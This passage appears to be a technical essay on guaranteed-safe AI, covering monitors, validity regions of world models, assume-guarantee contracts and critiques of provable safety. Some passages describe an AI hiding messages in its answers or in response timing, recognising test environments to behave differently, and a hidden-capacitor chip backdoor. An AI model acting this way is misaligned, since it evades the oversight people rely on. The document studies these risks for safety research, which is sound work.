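These rates are per trip, but researchers often measure them per image. If a trip takes 300 images and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 95% of trips end in a needless stop. To keep that share at 1%, the monitor can raise a false alarm on only about one image in 30,000.

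The missed-alarm rate also enters the safety bound. If a backup controller causes harm after a share b of the alarms that follow a real exit, then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm before exit) + q × m + q × (1 − m) × b.

With q = 0.001, m = 5% and b = 2%, the last two terms add up to about 0.00007. Without a monitor, we would have to count every exit as harm, which would add 0.001 to the bound. The proof for states inside V also has to cover needless stops, because an aircraft that halts on a busy taxiway can cause an accident.

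A checker can confirm this sum, but m has to come from tests with real exits. To show with 95% confidence that the missed-alarm rate is at most 5%, the monitor would have to detect 59 exits in a row. At one exit per 1,000 trips, that takes about 59,000 trips, and on each one someone has to determine by other means whether the aircraft left V. Engineers can produce exits much faster in a simulator, but the measured rate applies to real fog only if the simulated fog affects the network in the same way.

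## Combining models whose regions differ

ARIA's programme aims to have specialists write separate world models that other teams can combine. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand in a power-grid model. Ammann dropped this example from the current thesis, but she still wants a library of results about which models can be composed. Validity regions complicate composition because one model's output may lie outside the region where the next model is accurate.

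### Two checks that pass and a combination that fails

The numbers in this example are invented. Electricity demand is normally 30 gigawatts at this time of year. The grid model is accurate while demand stays within 10% of that norm, and engineers have used it to prove that the grid's frequency stays within safe limits. The epidemic model is accurate while at most 10% of the population is infected. Today 3% are infected, and the epidemic model predicts a lockdown that cuts electricity demand by 15%.

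| Check | Value | Validity region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic model alone | 3% infected | At most 10% infected | Passes |
| Grid model alone, today | 30 GW | 27 to 33 GW | Passes |
| Grid model with the predicted lockdown | 25.5 GW | 27 to 33 GW | Fails |

Neither team made a mistake. The epidemiologists had no reason to know the grid model's limits, and the grid engineers tested their model with ordinary demand. Low demand can be dangerous for a grid because fewer large generators are running, so the frequency falls faster if one fails. If software passed the 25.5 gigawatts to the grid model without checking it against the model's limits, the model would still return a frequency, and the safety proof would appear to cover the lockdown.

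### Assume-guarantee contracts

Manufacturers have a similar problem when they assemble a car or an aircraft from parts that different suppliers design. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a mathematical model of contracts for such parts. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the assumptions about the part's surroundings and G is what the part guarantees when those assumptions hold. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) states that one purpose is to complement the legal contract between manufacturer and supplier with a technical one.

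Let p be the percentage of people infected and c the percentage by which demand falls below the norm. The two models could have these contracts:

| Model | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 0 ≤ p ≤ 10 | 0 ≤ c ≤ 5p |
| Grid | −10 ≤ c ≤ 10 | The frequency stays within safe limits |

Before anyone connects the models, the checker has to prove that the epidemic model's guarantee implies the grid model's assumption:

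0 ≤ p ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ c ≤ 5p ⇒ −10 ≤ c ≤ 10

This is false, and p = 3 with c = 15 is a counterexample. The checker therefore rejects the connection before a lockdown occurs.

A part fulfils its contract if G holds in all surroundings that satisfy A. The contract guarantees nothing in other surroundings, so A works like the command `assume V`. For example, a blackout at 25.5 gigawatts would not violate the grid's contract. Contracts are therefore useful only if someone checks the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves.

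Contracts also show which updates are safe. A new version of a part can replace the old one without a new proof for the whole system if it works under all the conditions the old version did and guarantees at least as much under them. If the grid engineers extend their model to cover demand cuts of up to 20%, existing proofs remain valid. If the epidemiologists discover that lockdowns can cut demand by more than their model allows, someone has to check every connected model again.

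### The region of two models in series

The combination of the two models is still usable in some conditions. Let V₁ be the region of the epidemic model, V₂ that of the grid model, and G₁(p, c) the epidemic model's guarantee. The combined region is

V = { p : p ∈ V₁, and c ∈ V₂ for every c that G₁(p, c) allows }.

The words "for every c" are necessary because the epidemic model gives a range, not a single value. The largest cut in that range is 5p, so the condition is 5p ≤ 10. The combined model is therefore valid for p ≤ 2, although the epidemic model alone is valid up to p = 10.

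A looser guarantee makes this region smaller. If the maximum cut is 8p%, the limit is p ≤ 1.25, and if the epidemiologists guaranteed nothing about demand, the combined region would be empty. Other influences on demand count against the same 10% margin. If the maximum cut is 5p% and the weather can also move demand by 4% of the norm, the condition becomes 5p + 4 ≤ 10, or p ≤ 1.2. If a weather team and an epidemic team each checked only that their own effect on demand stayed within 10%, the two effects together could still take the grid model out of its region.

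As with a single model, the proof also requires p, the share of people infected, to stay in the combined region. If p is 1.5% today and doubles every fortnight, the models can be combined now but not for a forecast of the next month, because p would leave the region during that time.

The combined contract's condition, p ≤ 2, no longer includes the variable c. This makes the contract shorter and easier to read, but a monitor that checks only p would miss a false guarantee. If 1.5% of people are infected and demand falls by 12%, p is inside the combined region but the grid model is outside its own. A monitor should therefore also check the connections inside a combined model.

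### Feedback loops

The grid also affects the epidemic, since hospitals need electricity. Suppose the epidemic model guarantees that demand falls by at most 10%, provided the hospitals have power, and the grid model guarantees power for the hospitals, provided demand falls by at most 10%. Each guarantee implies the other model's assumption, so the check for models in series passes in both directions.

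This doesn't prove that either guarantee holds. If the hospitals have no power and demand has fallen by 30%, both assumptions are false, so both models still satisfy their contracts. Similarly, if two numbers x and y are always equal, "if y ≤ 1, then x ≤ 1" and "if x ≤ 1, then y ≤ 1" are both true, even when x and y are 5.

Time can make the argument valid. Engineers would have to prove that

1. both guarantees hold on the first day,
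2. if the hospitals have had power up to today, demand falls by at most 10% tomorrow, and
3. if demand has fallen by at most 10% up to today, the hospitals have power tomorrow.

By induction, both guarantees hold every day, for the same reason that a robot can't take a first step out of its region. But the delay must be real. If a power cut changed demand within seconds, a proof in one-day steps would wrongly assume a delay.

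Some verification tools already use this argument. The documentation of HAMR, a toolchain for embedded software, describes a proof that follows the components through one period of a fixed schedule. The condition at the end of the period must imply the condition at the start, so that the argument can repeat for the next period. For each connection, the tools also prove once that the producer's guarantee implies the consumer's assumption.

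Finding suitable contracts for a loop is harder than checking them. If the grid engineers assume less about demand, they may be able to guarantee less about power, which weakens what the epidemiologists can guarantee about demand. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) presents a method for finding contracts in networks where every subsystem may affect every other, but only for linear systems that influence each other weakly.

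### Capucci and Myers on combining stability proofs

At ARIA's workshop in December 2023, participants asked whether safety proofs for a system's components could yield a proof for the whole system. They suggested using the Grothendieck construction, a standard way in category theory to assemble a family of structures into one. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) carry out a version of this idea with ARIA funding.

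They describe each part as a Moore machine, which has a state s. An input i changes the state to u(s, i), and the output v(s) depends only on the state. With φ for "the state is safe", α for the assumption about inputs and γ for the guarantee about outputs, a part is certified if

φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)).

The upper line means that the safe states form an invariant as long as the inputs satisfy the assumption. The output does not depend on the current input, so the guarantee at any moment holds without any assumption about the input at that moment. This delay makes reasoning about loops valid.

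The diagram that connects the parts needs a certificate too. Capucci and Myers require that the parts' guarantees imply the combined system's guarantee, and that the parts' guarantees and the combined system's assumption together imply every part's assumption. If the parts and the diagram are all certified, so is the combined system. For the epidemic and the grid, the diagram meets both conditions only if the combined system assumes p ≤ 2.

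The paper's main application is stability, meaning that a system returns to rest after a disturbance. The usual certificate is a Lyapunov function, a number φ that is 0 at rest, positive everywhere else, and shrinks over time. For a part with an input a, the condition is

rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − φ + λ(φ).

Here α(a) limits how strongly the input can increase φ, and the slack λ is how far φ's rate of shrinking may fall below its full rate. The slack must stay below φ, or φ might not shrink at all.

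Two invented water tanks show why slack matters. The upper tank drains into the lower one, x and y are the deviations of their levels from normal in metres, and a is a disturbance in the upper tank's inflow in metres per hour. A dot marks a rate of change:

ẋ = −x + a

ẏ = −y + x

Since 2ax ≤ a² + x², the rate of change of x² is at most a² − x². Likewise, the rate of change of y² is at most x² − y². Each tank therefore has a certificate with no slack. But when the two bounds are added, the lower tank's x² cancels the upper tank's −x². The sum, a² − y², doesn't prove that a deviation in the upper tank shrinks.

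It helps to count the upper tank double. For φ = 2x² + y², the rate of change is at most 2a² − x² − y², which is at most 2a² − φ/2. The connection now uses only half the available slack, and both levels return to normal once the disturbance stops. Capucci and Myers give a general condition of this kind for two stable systems in series, in which a slack function applied to the upstream system's guarantee must be at least as large as the downstream system's assumption. (The printed formula seems to have two indices swapped.)

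A loop can make this impossible. Suppose a pump also feeds the lower tank's deviation back into the upper tank, so that ẋ = −x + gy + a. If the upper tank is given weight w, the connections leave enough slack only if w > 1 and wg² < 1. Such a w exists only if g < 1. With g = 1 and no disturbance, both tanks can stay 10 centimetres too high forever, so the failure to certify the system is correct.

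### Guarantees that hold only locally

Capucci and Myers allow the set of states and the set of inputs to be bounded, so their method can combine certificates that hold only in a region. Every possible output of one part must then lie in the input set of the next. If the grid model's input set contains only cuts of up to 10%, it cannot take its input from an epidemic model that may output a 15% cut.

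However, their definition of local stability covers only trajectories that stay inside the bounded set of states, so engineers have to prove separately that the system stays there. For the two tanks without the pump, suppose the models are accurate only for deviations of up to 0.2 metres. If φ starts below 0.04 and the disturbance is always smaller than 0.1, then φ can't rise above 0.04, because at 0.04 its rate of change is less than 2 × 0.01 − 0.02 = 0. Both deviations therefore stay within 0.2 metres. The same function φ gives the proof, but only for disturbances smaller than 0.1, and the combined contract has to state that limit.

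The parts must also have matching states of rest, meaning that when the upstream part is at rest, its output is the input at which the downstream part is at rest. The tanks meet this condition, but a lockdown of several months would give the grid a new normal level of demand. The engineers would then have to treat the change as one long disturbance or write a new certificate for the new level.

No tool implements this mathematics yet. Capucci and Myers leave implementation to future work, along with an extension to supermartingales, which would suit ARIA's probabilistic certificates.

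### Tools that calculate with contracts

In *Pacti*, Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) present software that calculates the combined region of two parts. In their introductory example, one part assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees that its output o is at most i. The next part assumes o ≤ 1, so Pacti derives i ≤ 1 for the combination. They note that earlier tools, such as OCRA and AGREE, check whether given contracts fit together but offer little help in calculating new ones.

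Pacti can also work out what a missing part would have to guarantee. In one case study, a car approaches a crosswalk, and the designers know the contracts for the whole car and for its controller. Pacti calculates how often the camera system must recognise a pedestrian at a distance d between 1 and 10:

recognition rate ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, and recognition rate ≥ 0.6.

At distance 1, the camera system has to recognise about 96% of pedestrians. At distance 10, the contract for the whole car requires a probability of safe behaviour of at least 0, which is no requirement. The camera system still has to recognise at least 60%, because the controller's contract covers only recognition rates of 60% or more. A limit on where one model is valid thus becomes a requirement for another part. Incer and colleagues derived the controller's contract from sampled rates and don't claim that it holds outside the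 sampled range.

The case studies are small compared with a national power grid. In another, five robots cross a grid of squares without colliding, and Pacti calculates their safe moves one time step at a time. The researchers also ran the resulting paths on real robots. Further examples come from synthetic biology and digital circuits, and *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies Pacti to aerospace design.

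Pacti accepts only linear inequalities. The contracts for the epidemic and the grid have this form, but "the obstacle is at least v²/14 metres away" doesn't. An engineer would have to replace the curve with a conservative straight-line bound. Even the rule that two robots may not share a square has to be split into several cases. Pacti also does not allow two parts to be combined in a loop if each part's assumptions depend on the other's outputs. This restriction is safe, but it excludes the hospitals and the grid.

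AI agents could also write the contracts. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write compatible specifications for programs with two to five interacting functions. The models struggled, although newer ones may do better. A checker would catch incompatible specifications, but it couldn't supply better ones.

### Conditions that no contract mentions

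A contract covers only the variables it names. If 1.5% of people are infected and demand falls by 7.5%, the epidemic and grid models pass every check described so far. But the proof about the grid's frequency may also assume that a crew repairs a broken power line within four hours. Suppose the epidemic leaves some of the crew ill and repairs take twelve hours. The checker can't detect that the assumption is now false, because neither contract has a variable for repair time.

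If the grid engineers had written "repair time ≤ 4 hours" as an assumption, the checker would have found no model that guarantees it. The condition would then have become an assumption of the combined model, and an auditor could have asked who was responsible for it. This is another reason to turn constants into variables, as with ModelPlex's monitors, but doing so helps only with dependencies that someone has thought of.

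Two models can also use the same name for different quantities. The epidemiologists might use "demand" for all the electricity people consume, while the grid engineers use it for what power stations have to supply, which is less on a sunny day because of rooftop solar panels. Suppose consumption falls 8%, from 30 to 27.6 gigawatts, while solar panels supply 3 gigawatts. The power stations then supply 24.6 gigawatts, 18% below the norm of 30. A checker that compares "8%" with "at most 10%" would wrongly accept the connection.

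Contracts can also easily omit the condition that the models leave their regions independently. Suppose the epidemic model and the grid model each have a 1% probability of leaving their regions. If the two events are independent, the probability that both happen at once is 0.01%. If a heat wave fills the hospitals and also raises demand for air conditioning, that probability could be as high as 1%. A design that relies on one system to compensate for the other could then fail up to a hundred times as often as its designers calculated by assuming independence. The probability that at least one model leaves its region is at most 2%, the sum of the two probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

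## Who establishes that the model is right inside its region

Contracts, monitors and invariants help keep a system in the region where its model is accurate, or detect that it has left, but they don't show that the model is accurate there. The checker has to accept that claim as an axiom, whether it concerns the tank's maximum inflow, a robot's Lipschitz constant or how much a lockdown cuts electricity demand. Some researchers want to take these axioms from physics, which rests on far more experiments than anyone could run on a single tank.

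### Proofs based on physical law

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that dangerous machines should act only after secure hardware has checked a proof. A DNA synthesizer, for example, would not run without a proof of safety. It wouldn't matter how intelligent or malicious the AI behind an order was, because no AI can prove a false statement or break the laws of physics. They call a system, whether software, hardware or an institution, "provably compliant" if it provably meets a formal specification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explains that "provable" here means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not that a judge would be persuaded.

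Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every possible world that satisfies them. A computer has only finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it.

This works for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but the tank's axioms don't describe it completely. If they allow a maximum inflow of 0.16 metres a minute, the proof fails even if the real supply never goes above 4 bar and the tank is safe. Gödel's theorem also can't show whether the real world satisfies the axioms.

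Tegmark and Omohundro list this link to the real world among their open problems. A computation can approximate any physical system, and they want methods that bound the approximation error and turn it into a bound on the system's behaviour. They also mention an attack that shows how a chip can differ from its digital model. A rare instruction charges a capacitor hidden in the chip, which eventually opens a back door. The instruction is harmless in the model, so a proof that the model is secure would be valid. The supply voltage and temperature could stay in their normal ranges during the attack, so a monitor that checked only those would raise no alarm. They would prevent such attacks with protected factories and chips that are easy to inspect. That seems sensible, but trust in the model then depends on the factory and the inspectors.

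### A specification that includes the limits of physics

Dalrymple and colleagues say such a guarantee would require someone to prove that the world model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Besides safety, the specification would have to require that the system never leave the domain in which those laws are known to be accurate. They think current theories are completely accurate in some domains, since the effects of quantum gravity, for example, appear irrelevant to today's AI systems.

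Let x be the tank's full physical state, down to every molecule, and x′ its state a minute later. The engineer's model describes only the water level. It is a "sound abstraction" if, whenever physics allows the tank to go from x to x′, the model allows the corresponding change in water level. Nobody could check this molecule by molecule, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building up in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. They still expect the computation to be immense.

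The proposal deals well with two of the three claims people make when they call a model valid. The verifier has to prove that the system will stay in V because the specification requires it, much as it would for the command `assert V`. The claim that the model is accurate inside V rests on a proof of abstraction and on centuries of experiments. Measurements are still needed to establish the third claim, that the system is in V now.

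However, the laws of physics don't determine how wide the inlet pipe is or whether a neighbour owns a hose. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics isn't enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Engineers would have to infer those facts from data and allow suitably for uncertainty.

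The claim of accuracy covers both physical laws and facts about a particular tank or cell. The evidence for the laws is overwhelming, but the evidence for the facts is no better than before, and in most applications nearly all the doubt is about those facts. The region in which quantum gravity doesn't matter includes every water tank on Earth, even those with leaking valves, so requiring the system to stay inside it excludes very little. A useful safety proof for the tank needs a much smaller V.

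Physical theory improves models. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is strong evidence for basing models on physics where possible. But the 0.4% figure came from observing how many bridges failed, and a proof would not have supplied it.

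Physics may also be revised, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof based on current physics might then lose its relevance. Past revisions mostly left the older theory accurate where people had tested it, and engineers still design bridges with Newton's laws. The requirement to stay in a well-tested domain is therefore a fair answer, unless an AI discovers something in that domain that physicists have missed. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) restricts the approach to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A limit on the AI's own abilities therefore becomes one of the conditions in V, and nobody knows how to write it as a formula.

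### Dickson on rules and data

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics whom Ammann answers, doubts that anyone can obtain formal guarantees about the physical world. He argues that guarantees will, at best, apply to simplified and uncertain representations of it, and only over short periods. A verifier would need detailed data about the initial conditions as well as the rules. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose developers had a guarantee that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail. They had no guarantee that the lander would land safely, or even that its computer wouldn't short-circuit.

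Ammann replies that a sound over-approximation, such as "the temperature stays below 50 degrees", can be accurate without being exact and doesn't need complete initial conditions. This answers the demand for complete data well. The tank's proof requires only that the level starts at or below 1.85 metres, which a cheap sensor can establish. The reply answers the doubt about accuracy less well. A range is easier to get right than a single number, but someone still has to find out whether the temperature really stays below 50 degrees.

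One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that this approximation has no certified error bound. A robot that misjudges one ball in a hundred can still win the match, but the tank's specification allows an overflow on only one day in 500.

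In her strongest example, Ammann says that a calculation can guarantee that a virus doesn't infect people. The calculation is much smaller than the molecular simulation of an entire human body that Dickson believes is needed to predict whether a virus is dangerous. For each pairing of a viral protein with a human cell-surface protein, the verifier models how the two interact in a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no viral protein can get the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts as a consequence of using a sound over-approximation.

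This replaces a hopeless calculation with a difficult one. But it is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete, including rare variants, and the model covers every way into a cell. HIV usually needs two different human surface proteins to enter, so a test that checked the virus against one human protein at a time might clear it. Virologists know this about HIV and would correct the model, but for a new virus they might not know which combinations to include.

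### Who decides which DNA is safe

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, raises a different objection to the DNA example in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that formally verifying that DNA is safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and he says that about 40% of the RNA in people is unknown.

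Omohundro answered in a comment under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic test for safe DNA. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that no rogue AI could make the synthesizer produce anything else. Their paper seems more ambitious, as it describes an AI for biochemical design that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans". The list is more credible because the proof needs a model of the synthesizer, not of the human body. The board's biologists would supply the evidence that the listed sequences are safe. They would also have to consider combinations, since a customer might be able to join two harmless fragments into a dangerous sequence.

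Dickson asks how anyone could know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the certificate and that the machine holds the right key, but it can't rule out a hidden capacitor in the chip. Ammann acknowledges that people would still need a reason to trust the hardware.

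### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds also objects more generally that a developer who presents a world model, a specification and a verifier then has to convince everyone that the model matches reality. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he says. He would prefer to discuss the threats directly, asking what people are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen.

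He is right that no proof removes the need to claim that the model is accurate. But a proof does settle whether the modelled system stays in V and stays safe there, for every input and over many steps, and people are bad at judging that by discussion. A commenter under Ammann's post similarly argues that guarantees for each component and connection confine possible errors to the gap between the model and the world and the gap between the specification and what people want. Discussing threats directly also depends on beliefs about the world, and usually leaves more of them unstated.

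Whether the move is worthwhile depends on whether the model is easier to check than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Similarly, the tank's model contains three assumptions, while a neural network that operates the valve might contain a million numbers. A model of a chatbot's effects would be harder to check than the chatbot, because it would have to include the chatbot's users. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots.

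Dalrymple and colleagues offer another argument that good enough models are possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, then sufficiently accurate world models can exist. However, a verifier's model has to be right for everything the AI might do, while the AI's own predictions have to be right only for the plan it chooses, and it can correct them along the way.

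### Why monitor a system with a guarantee?

A critical comment under Ammann's post calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Zac Hatfield-Dodds almost certainly wrote the comment, since another commenter agrees with it by writing "I agree with Zac".

The verifier proves only that the system is safe if it starts in V, stays there and has an accurate model. His criticism would be right if the guarantee were about the real world instead. A monitor is useful because the guarantee depends on these conditions, and it checks them as far as sensors allow. The criticism does apply to the word "guaranteed", which suggests that someone has also established the conditions. Ammann's claim that a backup restores safety after an alarm is conditional too. As with the monitors from ModelPlex, the alarm may come too late, and the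 backup needs a model that is still accurate at that point.

The same comment calls "risible" the claim that people can build sound over-approximations tight enough to prove anything interesting. This seems too pessimistic for narrow physical systems. The proofs about ACAS X need an upper limit on an intruder's acceleration, and engineers can estimate one from the aircraft type.

The objection is much stronger for human psychology. To stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers, Ammann would accept an answer only with a proof that it is the unique correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, and that choice carries one bit of information. Another commenter asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. In reply, someone suggests assuming that messages of fewer than N bits can't harm a person's mind, but adds that an AI might also send information through the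 time it takes to answer. A program could easily check the N-bit limit, but nobody knows a safe value of N.

### A million steps with an error rate of one in a million

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, for a model that is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, shows how much even a very good model leaves open. With an ε of one in a million and a million steps,

0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

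The proof thus guarantees only a 37% probability of safety. A million steps take about 23 months for the tank's controller, which acts once a minute, and 28 hours for a robot that acts ten times a second. The true probability of safety could be much higher, since many model errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't establish that.

Even the 37% depends on how the engineers define ε. The formula requires that, after any number of steps without an error, the probability of an error in the next step is at most ε. Suppose the model is certain to fail exactly once, at a random point in the million steps. Each step, taken alone, has an error probability of one in a million, but the probability of finishing without an error is zero. Engineers who know only these separate probabilities have to add them up, so they can guarantee only a 1 − nε probability of no errors, which is zero in this example.

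Engineers can support a value of ε by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If the true error rate were one in a million, the probability of no errors in N independent trials would be 0.999999^N. This falls to 5% at about three million trials, so that many trials without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most one in a million. If one error occurred, engineers would need about 4.7 million trials to show the same thing.

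| Steps in operation | Error rate per step (ε) | Guaranteed probability of safety | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440 | 1 in a million | 99.86% | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 37% | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 90% | 30 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99% | 300 million |

Three million one-minute trials on one tank take 5.7 years. A thousand tanks could complete them in about two days, but the trials would not be independent because every tank would have the same weather.

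In the last row, it takes 300 million error-free trials to support a guarantee of 99% over a million steps. Engineers could instead use those 300 million steps to run the complete system 300 times for a million steps each. If no harm occurred, they would know with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs are harmful, without any world model or proof. So if error-free trials are the only evidence for a model, the first proof that uses it saves no testing. A proof does save testing when engineers reuse the model for other controllers, or when much of the evidence already exists, as it does for the laws of physics.

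Redundancy can also reduce the number of trials needed. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of a concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete, and proposes physically enforced limits that don't depend on the state of the software. An overflow pipe that can carry away more water than the inlet supplies would be such a limit for the tank. Harm then requires both an error in the model and a blocked pipe. If the two are independent and each has a probability of one in 10,000 at any step, the probability of both is one in 100 million. Engineers could support the two figures with about 30,000 trials each, instead of 300 million for the combined figure. But independence is another claim about the world, and it might be false, since the same dirt in the water could jam the valve and block the pipe.

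### When deployment changes the states

The three million trials, like the 208 days of watching the tank, would have to come from the states the deployed system will visit, which its designers may not know in advance.

For example, suppose engineers measured the failure rate of the tank's valve with a controller that moved it ten times a day, and found a rate of at most one in a million per minute. If wear from movement causes the failures, the valve sticks with a probability of up to 0.000144 per movement. An AI controller might move the valve every minute to keep the water level steadier. The probability that the valve sticks would then be up to 19% a day, compared with 0.144% in the proof. The water level, the pressure and the time since the last service could all be inside V. The engineers left the frequency of movement out of V because it never changed with the old controller.

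A more capable AI is more likely to cause such problems because it finds ways of operating a system that nobody has tried. As the experiments with learned models showed, a planner may favour the states in which its model is wrong. People also change their behaviour in response to an AI, as drivers do when they become more aggressive around self-driving cars. If an AI managing a power grid lowered prices at night and many households then bought batteries, demand would follow a pattern absent from the old data. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations and advise developers to assume that conditions will change. They also warn that a system might recognise a test environment and behave differently in it, in which case the trials would come from the wrong states even if nothing else changed.

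At an ε of one in a million, limiting a deployment to 1,000 steps raises its guarantee to 99.9%. Over a thousand such deployments in a row, the guarantee falls back to 37% unless engineers compare the model with new data between deployments and correct it.

The safest requirement is that ε hold in every part of V, because then it doesn't matter which states the AI prefers. Random trials are a slow way to establish this. If the engineers divide V into 1,000 kinds of situation and need three million trials for each, they need three billion in total, or about 5,700 years of watching one tank. A physical theory can greatly reduce that number. If the flow through the valve grows with the square root of the pressure, measurements at 2, 3 and 4 bar support predictions for every pressure in between. Engineers have no such law for how often the valve moves or how households respond to cheap electricity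 at night.
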